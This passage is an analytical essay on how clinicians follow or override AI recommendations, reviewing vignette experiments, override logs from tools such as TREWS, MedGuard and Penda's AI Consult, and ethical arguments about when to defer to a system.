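An earlier study by the Michigan group behind the respiratory failure test used deliberately biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was causing a patient's respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw explanations of the models' output. According to the University of Michigan's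 *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations did not significantly change the loss of accuracy caused by the biased models.

The 2023 study also shows why the choice of comparison matters. Comparing the biased models only with the standard one would have shown a gap of about 14 points. It would not have shown that roughly 11 of those points were harm from the biased models and 3 were the lost benefit of the standard one.

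In the 2025 test, which covered treatment instead of diagnosis, Jabbour and colleagues had 259 clinicians decide whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. For the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong, the clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without its predictions. When they saw the predictions, that fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing at random whether to treat.

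When shown wrong predictions, clinicians gave unneeded treatments in 55% of the cases where they could have done so, up from 40% without AI, and withheld needed ones in 41%, up from 31%. Accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, though the study was too small to establish a difference between the groups. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may account for a little of the drop.

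Another group of clinicians in the same test saw, in place of each wrong prediction, a message that the model was deferring to them. They gave no more unneeded treatments than clinicians working alone, but they withheld needed ones in 42% of cases, compared with 31% for clinicians working alone. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent. A test therefore needs cases with no AI at all, because a tool that withholds its output still affects the decision.

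### Doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor and colleagues tested 38 intensive care physicians in a more realistic setting. One at a time, the physicians entered a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis. For each one, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, saw a recommendation, and chose the doses again. The physician also said whether they would stop the system if it were about to carry out the recommendation automatically. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe.

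The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). These are close to a catch rate and a false override rate, and few tests report both. Some of the 44 refusals may have been reasonable, because the physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely. Counting requests for a second opinion as catches raises the 83% to 92%, but this assumes the senior doctor would have refused the dose.

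The 83% catch rate is much higher than in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, where a mostly nurse sample rejected only half of the wrong recommendations. The conditions were also easier. The planted doses were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients. The researchers also asked them each time whether they would stop the recommendation, which nobody does on a ward.

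Recording the first dose allowed the researchers to measure influence as well as refusal:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

The score measures how far a physician moves from her first dose toward the recommended one, from 0 if she ignores the advice to 1 if she adopts it. For example, if she first chooses 100 milliliters an hour, sees a recommendation of 500 and settles on 200, her score is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this score between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician could therefore refuse an unsafe dose and still move toward it, and researchers who only counted refusals would conclude that she had caught the error.

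After one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Nearly all the physicians stuck to their decision, but two junior physicians accepted a recommendation they had just said they would stop.

### False labels and visible recoveries

In the tests so far, the clinician had to find the error in the details of a case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice that a system was wrong by watching what happened to their patients. They ran two pre-registered online experiments with people who said they worked as doctors. The first included 105 physicians who passed the attention checks, with an average of about 13 years of experience, and the second included 118, with an average of about 11.

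The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug not yet proven to work. Each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive." For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

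The labels were false, because the drug worked equally well for both types. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it. In the first experiment that was 70 − 20 = 50, and in the second it was 70 − 70 = 0.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
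| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated "highly sensitive" patients far more often than "lowly sensitive" ones and thought the drug worked better for them. In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and about 7 more of them would have recovered with the drug. Among the "highly sensitive" patients, fewer than 2 more would have recovered if the physician had treated them all.

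The physicians' own treatment decisions made the first drug hard to judge. A doctor needs to see untreated patients to know how well a drug works, but if she wants her patients to get better, she has good reason to treat nearly all of them. The physicians treated about 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average they saw only about three untreated ones out of 30. If each untreated patient has a 20% chance of recovery, the chance that none of three recovers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. So about half of the physicians with three untreated patients would have seen none of them recover, and to them the drug would have seemed to raise the recovery rate by about 70 percentage points.

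The physicians had better evidence about whether the labels were true, since checking that required comparing only treated patients. On average, about 19 of 27 treated "highly sensitive" patients and 12 of 17 treated "lowly sensitive" ones recovered, or about 70% of each group. An individual physician's results would have been noisier, and chance alone would produce a gap of 14 points or more about a third of the time, so failing to notice that the labels were false is more forgivable than it first appears.

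The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician treated 11 of the "lowly sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and could expect about 8 of the treated and 13 of the untreated to recover. Physicians nevertheless gave the useless drug an average rating of 47 for these patients. This also casts doubt on the one rating that looks right, the 51 in the first experiment, because physicians gave ratings close to 50 ("moderately effective," the middle of the scale) whether the drug worked or not.

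It is unclear how much of this was due to the AI, because every patient carried a label and there is no record of how the same physicians would have judged the drug without one. The labels must have caused the difference between the two types of patient, about 20 points in both experiments, since nothing else distinguished them. But they may not have caused the belief that a useless drug worked. People readily credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the researchers chose a 70% recovery rate because earlier studies had found that it encourages this illusion. The physicians also never saw the same labels attributed to a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive.

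Vinas and colleagues list several limits of their experiments. They relied on the participants' word that they were doctors. The task was artificial, with no medical history, no other illnesses and only a yes-or-no choice. They didn't tell the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and they think most of the physicians probably assumed it had. They also accept that following the label may have been sensible, since doctors learn to work within established classifications and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease. But they argue that the physicians should at least have based their effectiveness ratings on the recoveries they saw. This is a fair argument for the second experiment, but a weaker one for the "highly sensitive" patients in the first, where the physicians had so little to observe.

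Physicians who considered the AI more reliable didn't follow its labels more closely, and neither did those with a more positive attitude toward AI in general. The researchers had predicted that both would matter. If the finding holds up, a hospital can't identify the staff most likely to follow a faulty tool by asking how much they trust it.

### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Clinicians can usually choose whether to consult an LLM, which might protect them if they use it only when it helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical references and, if they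 wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers offered 22 physicians recommendations without errors and the other 22 a set with errors inserted into three of the six.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

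These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong answer. Suppose they cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three that the researchers did not alter. The raw gap of 11.6 points would then come entirely from the other three cases, where it would be about 23 points. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician, so the rest saw no wrong answers.

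According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial aimed to measure how far physicians over-rely on the model's suggestions, but its design doesn't quite do that. Both groups had GPT-4o, so the 14-point difference between them combines any harm from the wrong advice with the loss of help from the right advice. This trial alone can't establish whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done with no AI, or whether physicians should avoid the model. It also can't establish whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

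A third group, trained but without the model, would have shown how much of the 14-point gap was harm from wrong advice rather than lost help from right advice. A trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is an imperfect substitute because its physicians hadn't taken the course. In that trial, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. If right advice adds only 2 points, nearly all of the 14 would be harm. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes recent work suggesting that LLMs help more when physicians have had training in AI, so lost help could be a larger part of the gap for trained physicians.

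One could also object that the result has little to do with AI, since wrong information may lower performance whatever its source, even if it comes from a colleague's note. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, which lends this objection some support. To test it for an LLM's answers, researchers would have to give some physicians the same wrong text under a colleague's name.

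The objection is a good argument against calling the result automation bias. It matters less to a hospital that relies on its physicians to catch the model's errors, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. But it does affect the choice of remedy, because if physicians are vulnerable to any plausible wrong statement, giving them a quick way to check the facts may do more good than teaching them about the weaknesses of AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested warnings as another remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

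### What vignette studies leave out

Clinicians in the 2025 treatment test completed nine cases in about 20 minutes, at home or at work, for a $50 gift card. It's hard to say whether people catch more or fewer errors under these conditions than they would on a ward.

Clinicians reading vignettes might catch fewer errors than they would in practice because nothing is at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which also covers fields outside medicine, found that many of the studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no knowledge of the task or interest in the outcome. Studies of experts doing tasks from their real work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review that includes 13 studies separating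 right from wrong advice, likewise reports that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. Clinicians reading a vignette also can't examine the patient, or learn from a nurse about a missed tablet that the written case leaves out.

Clinicians in a test rarely have other wards to look after at the same time. Rosbach and colleagues put some of their pathology experts under time pressure. These experts didn't abandon right answers for wrong ones more often, although there were too few such cases to rule out an increase. However, their estimates did move closer to the AI's wrong ones. Participants in a study of AI advice may also suspect that some of it is wrong, while a doctor who has seen a tool perform well for six months has little reason to.

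Short tests can't show how clinicians change over those six months. Jacobs and colleagues told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so that they wouldn't form a view of any one system's accuracy. On a ward they would form such a view, which could teach them where the tool fails or make them complacent.

Most vignettes also end when the clinician picks an answer. They test whether she notices an error and judges it correctly, but not whether she can cancel the order in time or whether a senior colleague will reinstate it. The planted error is nearly always something shown on the screen, and few tests leave out an alert that should have appeared.

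A hospital can make up for some of this by running its own test. It could take past cases from its wards, plant the kinds of errors its tool is known to make, including missed alerts, and have staff work through the cases in their usual software near the end of a shift. Some staff should get the same cases with the tool switched off, so the hospital can tell whether the tool affects how often clinicians make mistakes.

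## Reading override records from tools in use

If a hospital uses a tool that logs each recommendation and the clinician's response, it has a record of how its staff treated recommendations for real patients. Anyone with access to the log can calculate the override rate, which is the share of all recommendations that clinicians override, with little effort, but the rate is easy to misread.

### What the override rate leaves out

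Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians override 200. The log shows an override rate of 20% whether those 200 include all of the wrong recommendations or none of them.

| | Errors caught | Right recommendations rejected | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians override at random | 20 | 180 | 20% | 20% |
| Clinicians recognize every error | 100 | 100 | 100% | 11% |
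| Clinicians recognize no errors | 0 | 200 | 0% | 22% |

The override log looks the same whether clinicians override at random or recognize every error. Overriding at random protects patients no better than chance, while clinicians who recognize every error let none through, although they also reject 100 sound recommendations.

The override rate combines the two rates that matter:

overrides = (catch rate × wrong recommendations) + (false override rate × right recommendations)

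In the example, 200 = (catch rate × 100) + (false override rate × 900). Any catch rate from 0% to 100% can satisfy this equation, but the false override rate has to lie between 11% and 22%, because right recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. The rarer a tool's errors are, the harder it is to tell from its override rate whether clinicians catch them.

Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. If doctors override 20% of recommendations in January and 10% in June, the tool may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading the recommendations. If a hospital has told its nurses to follow sepsis alerts, a low override rate may only show that the nurses followed that instruction.

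### What to add to the log

To calculate the catch rate, the hospital has to find out which recommendations were wrong. It can ask experts to review a random sample, which must include recommendations that clinicians followed, because reviewing only the overrides would never uncover an error that reached a patient. Clinicians in the example followed 800 recommendations. If they overrode at random, 80 of those were wrong, and experts reviewing only 100 of them would find about 10 errors. If clinicians recognized every error, the experts would find none.

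The reviewers should decide what the patient needed before they learn what the tool recommended or what the clinician did. Otherwise the tool's recommendation may sway them as it swayed the clinician.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough version of this method at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. A health worker drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from an LLM, and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and assessed the plans without knowing which had been written with the LLM's help. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Few hospitals could afford to examine every patient twice, but many could do so for a few days a year. Saving the clinician's first draft, as some of the vignette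 studies did, costs even less.

Reviewers can use patients' outcomes to find cases worth examining. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient is in intensive care with sepsis the next day, someone should review that dismissal. A good outcome is weaker evidence about the decision, because a patient can recover despite a wrong one.

Clinicians' reasons for overriding are useful mainly in bulk. If 40 doctors in a month write that their patient was taking steroids, the hospital has probably found a flaw in the model. Reasons chosen from a menu are easier to count than free text, but a hurried doctor may pick whichever item closes the window fastest.

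### Published override rates

Published override rates rarely come with this extra information. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, reviewed 50 studies of predictive tools in 17 specialties. They report that four studies gave override rates, ranging from 12% to 38%, but later state that only one did, so the range may be unreliable. In 38 of the 50 studies, researchers ran the tool on past records, where no clinician could override anything.

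Clinicians have overridden older rule-based medication alerts more often, in 46.2% to 96.2% of cases, according to a systematic review cited in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The share of those overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A hospital's 90% override rate therefore doesn't show whether its doctors are sensibly dismissing unhelpful alerts or ignoring real dangers.

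The tools do different jobs, and researchers don't all count the same thing as an override, so we can't conclude from these ranges that clinicians agree with machine-learning recommendations.

MedGuard, a machine-learning prescription checker from the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, flags a drug that matches no diagnosis in the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis that would explain it. In 2023, 44 physicians at a hospital in Taiwan wrote 438,558 prescriptions with MedGuard running. It flagged 10,006 of them, and the physicians accepted at least one suggestion for 5,658 of the flagged prescriptions (56.55%). That percentage excludes the other 428,552 prescriptions, for which the physicians had nothing to accept or reject, even if MedGuard had missed an error.

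Accepting a suggestion often meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record. For example, physicians accepted 92 suggestions about amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and each time they added a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A more complete record is useful, but the patient's prescription may not change. A doctor could also accept a plausible diagnosis just to clear the alert, and this would appear in the log as a success.

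In an earlier MedGuard study that Liu and colleagues describe, physicians accepted 48.88% of alerts but changed the prescription after only 28.08% of those they accepted. About 14% of all alerts therefore led to a changed prescription. Another earlier study counted an alert as accepted even if the physician only acknowledged it.

Acceptance in the 2023 study ranged from 96.59% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, to protect patients who take steroids, but MedGuard tended to suggest that these patients had acid reflux or an ulcer. Surgeons also accepted none of its suggestions. They had a similar problem with colchicine, which they gave for inflammation after operations but MedGuard linked to gout. Many of these refusals were probably correct, so a hospital that ranked its departments by acceptance would have ranked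 some of them low for making good decisions.

Acceptance also fell over the year, from 72% to 51%. Liu and colleagues suggest that physicians learned to avoid the obvious mismatches, which left more borderline cases among the alerts. But acceptance would also have fallen if physicians were growing tired of the alerts, and the group changed as it grew from 17 physicians to 44.

### Sepsis alerts

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a machine-learning tool that warns hospital staff of possible sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians respond to its alerts. They can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The pause option improves the log by separating dismissed alerts from deferred decisions.

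Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts. Henry and colleagues note that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. The clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or roughly 10,700 out of 28,100.

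Counting every unconfirmed alert as an override gives an override rate of 62%, far above the range in Waldock and colleagues' review. But the main purpose of such an alert is to get a doctor to examine the patient. A doctor who does so and rules out sepsis has used the alert as intended, even though the log records a disagreement.

The 38% figure also depends on the clinicians' own judgments. If a doctor dismisses an alert about a patient who has sepsis, the log records a false alarm, which understates the tool's accuracy and hides the doctor's mistake. Only later diagnoses can correct this. Some clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed said they would be more willing to act on early alerts if they had seen patients develop sepsis after someone dismissed an alert. A hospital could find such cases in its records and show them to staff.

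A separate outcome study by Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomize response times, and clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards or when the illness is typical and easier to treat. The difference therefore does not reliably measure the harm done by ignoring an alert.

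A much weaker tool can have a similar override log. The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 (12%) of them. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been correct in about 88% of the flagged stays. Dismissing them all could still be unwise, because acting on a 12% chance can be right if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

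The model also failed to flag 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis, and none of these misses would appear in an override log.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the TREWS hospitals. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the older sepsis alert had. Their limited understanding didn't trouble them much. The physicians said that they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with an alert, and they gave great weight to what they saw at the bedside. At their request, the hospital's version of TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so that they had something to verify. Because the interviews recorded how these clinicians saw their own decisions, they can't be used to measure how often an alert changed one.

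### LLM warnings in Kenyan clinics

The fullest records come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged. She enters her own decision before the warning appears, so the software can compare it with what she does afterward.

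Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits. About half of the clinicians saw AI Consult's signals. For the rest, the software stored its warnings without showing them. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red," meaning that at least one red signal was unresolved when the visit ended.

At first that share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were resolving hardly more of the problems than those who didn't. Without the silent comparison group, Penda would have known only that most visits ended with no red signal, and might have assumed that clinicians were heeding the tool.

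Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound. They made the software faster, coached the clinicians, and told each clinician how they ranked against colleagues. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

Staff who know that managers are watching a rate have a reason to clear warnings they disagree with. Korom and colleagues have some evidence that clinicians did more than clear the warnings. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the warnings. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

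The reviewers' ratings also show how well AI Consult's signals identified errors. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment signal ended on red, including silent signals, and in 34% of visits where it ended on green. By their ratings, then, about a third of the final treatment signals of either color were wrong. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the color, so those signals would have done little to help a clinician identify errors. The ratings are rough, because pairs of reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

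A randomized trial followed at 16 Penda clinics, this time with no rewards for following the advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of six family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better diagnosis rating were 74% higher, and the treatment plans were also better.

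Patients did not clearly benefit. The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

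The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings. It considered the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

These totals put limits on the false override rate. If only outright refusals count as overrides, the officers overrode 232 pieces of advice. If those included all 82 pieces of neutral or unsafe advice, the other 150 were safe. If they included none of the 82, all 232 were safe. The officers therefore rejected between 16% and 25% of the safe advice. The totals put no limits on the catch rate, because the officers could have refused all 42 pieces of unsafe advice or none of them.

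The panel judged that the officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers refused the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they must have followed it wholly or partly in at least 484 of these 716. Since nearly all of the advice was safe, the panel probably objected most often to officers leaving out part of it. If so, under-reliance was far more common in these clinics than over-reliance. But the officers had examined the patients and the panel had not, and some officers may have had good reasons they didn't record.

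Some warnings helped. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with alerting her to a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. She followed the tool's advice and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis from independent evidence.

Another Kenyan project has collected the data for a catch rate without calculating one. AIFYA, an LLM tool for newborn care, requires clinicians to acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation, and logs every response. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026), neonatologists reviewed the tool's recommendations in 118 scenarios and rated 88 correct, 18 partly correct and 12 incorrect. The study did not assess whether clinicians had accepted them. Checking the log for how clinicians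 responded to the 12 incorrect recommendations would give a first, very rough catch rate.

### Opioid risk scores

NarxCare is an American system that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Prescribers and pharmacists see the score alongside other information in the patient's record, but they can't see how the software calculated it. The company that makes NarxCare has not fully disclosed the inputs and, according to *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023), refuses to reveal how it weights them.

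The law professor Jennifer Oliva argues that the score's inputs include a patient's criminal record, any history of sexual assault, and the distance traveled to a doctor or pharmacy. A long journey could mean that a patient is collecting prescriptions from many doctors, or that she lives in the countryside. A prescriber who sees only a high score can't tell which of these, if either, produced it.

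In the best-known case, a hospital discharged a woman called Kathryn, who had endometriosis, a painful condition, while she was still unwell. This was in July 2020, after the hospital had told her that some of the risk scores in her chart were very high. Pharmacies also turned her away. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) report in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that her record included her pet's medication, which had raised her score. Anyone who asked her about the unfamiliar drugs might have found the error without knowing how the software worked.

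Kathryn's case is evidence that a wrong score can lead to a refusal of care. It's harder to find evidence that prescribers generally defer to the scores. Both papers cite an interview study by Leichtling and colleagues, in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with "worrisome" profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe these clinicians as users of automated risk scores. But the profiles came from drug monitoring programs, which are state databases of the controlled drugs pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. A doctor can read such a list and judge it for herself. The exception for verifiable conditions also suggests that these clinicians still looked for their own evidence.

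The claim that prescribers defer to the score itself rests mostly on argument. Oliva points out that doctors who prescribe opioids to a high-scoring patient risk legal liability and the loss of their license. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that prescribers are, in effect, expected to accept the system's recommendations. This is a plausible account of the pressure on prescribers, but it doesn't establish how often they give in. Giving in also differs from blind trust, since a doctor who fears these penalties may refuse a prescription even after checking the score and deciding that it is wrong. Measuring either response would require records of what prescribers decided at each score and some way to tell which scores were misleading.

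### Recommended treatments for tuberculosis and anemia

Records of whether clinicians followed recommendations would be especially valuable for tools that recommend a specific treatment, because any departure is easy to see. The two studies below asked clinicians about their use of such tools but did not count their decisions.

In a trial in South Africa's Free State province, a machine-learning tool used the genome of each patient's tuberculosis bacteria to recommend a combination of drugs. Trang, Barrenechea-Pulache and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and challenges of next generation sequencing-guided individualized treatment*, held one group discussion with 11 health workers who had treated patients in the trial. Some said they hesitated when the tool recommended drugs that rank low in the treatment guidelines, or paired two drugs that the guidelines keep apart. Sometimes a recommended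 drug was out of stock, or the recommendation arrived after the patient was well into standard treatment.

A log would show all of these as departures from the tool's advice, although a departure caused by a stock shortage doesn't reflect clinical judgment. This is a good reason to record why clinicians depart from the advice. In response to the health workers' objections, the developers changed the tool so that it now departs from the standard regimen only when the bacteria resist one of the drugs in it.

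The dialysis tool, at a hospital in Taiwan, recommends doses of iron and of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production. It applies written rules rather than machine learning, so it is only a partial guide to the newer tools. Yang, Cheng and Kuo (2025), in *Qualitative study on physicians’ acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, interviewed 17 kidney specialists there, who estimated that they adopted 50% to 90% of its recommendations. That implies an override rate of 10% to 50%, but the specialists were relying on memory and speaking to a senior colleague.

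An earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite linked physicians' adherence to the tool with better control of anemia. This is evidence that the recommendations were good on average, but physicians could have achieved this result either by checking each dose carefully or by accepting every dose unread.

### Compliance without checking

Frequent agreement with a tool does not by itself show that clinicians depend on it, because the log does not record whether they checked a recommendation before accepting it. A kidney specialist who works out a dose and finds that it matches the tool's recommendation leaves the same record as one who accepts the recommended dose without looking at the blood results.

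The most direct evidence of such compliance comes from the specialists in Taiwan, some of whom admitted that they occasionally adopted a recommended dose without re-evaluating the patient, particularly when they were busy. Others described more of a quick check, accepting the dose if it seemed close to what they had in mind. Some also thought they might leave a drug unchanged if the tool made no recommendation, which could lead to errors of omission.

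One of the South African health workers was dependent in a different way. The participant said many of the resistance patterns in the genome reports were unfamiliar, so "I have to trust what it says." But the same person objected to one of the tool's drug combinations because it broke the guidelines. A clinician may be able to check some parts of a recommendation but not others.

The TREWS interviews also include a secondhand report from a clinician who feared that people would let a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing patients, and who said, "I've seen it happen."

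This is very little evidence, and the clearest part of it concerns a tool that doesn't use machine learning. None of these statements identifies a wrong recommendation that someone followed unchecked, or shows how often that happens. The records contain far more evidence of clinicians declining advice, including good advice, but this may be partly because hospitals' records show refusals and don't distinguish unchecked acceptance from agreement.

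A hospital could look for the missing evidence in its own software. Many record systems store which pages of a chart a clinician opened and when. Reviewers could find wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted even though a test result in the chart contradicted them, then count the clinicians who never opened that result. This would undercount those who did not read the result, because others will have opened the page without reading it.

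## Deciding when to override and when to defer

The Kenyan clinical officers rejected far more sound advice than unsafe advice, so urging clinicians to override more often could harm patients. Clinicians need a way to decide which disagreements to act on. Writers on medical ethics have proposed three rules: follow the system, overrule it, or ask another clinician. Pozzi and colleagues apply all three to one hypothetical patient in a 2026 article on disagreements between clinicians and AI.

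A 75-year-old patient comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Without treatment, embolisms kill up to 30% of patients. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing, but anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding. This patient has bled from the gut before and has chronic kidney disease. The clot is also small and in a minor branch, where it may not need treatment. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

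In a hypothetical case, a hospital has routinely used a system called PE-TER for more than five years, and it performs about as well as the hospital's clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr. Parker, an experienced physician, would instead give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worried about bleeding because of bad experiences with anticoagulants.

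### Following the system

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch predict that if AI systems come to surpass clinicians in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, clinicians will have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the system's. They are uneasy about this prospect, because following a system that nobody can explain conflicts with patient-centered medicine. They accept that a clinician's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her for departing from the recommendation, but she would have to justify it.

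Grote and Berens, whose argument Pozzi and colleagues also discuss, imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its answer. Grote and Berens think deferring would seem reasonable, because developers have probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts, so the dermatologist would in effect be disagreeing with many others.

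Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, and that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

If Dr. Parker deferred, she would give the full dose, which neither of the first two arguments supports here. PE-TER is only about as good as the hospital's clinicians, so Bjerring and Busch's condition isn't met. And unlike the experts behind PE-TER, Dr. Parker has examined this patient. She may also have a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. In the case as written, PE-TER compares the patient with stable, generally healthy people who did best on a full dose, but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding.

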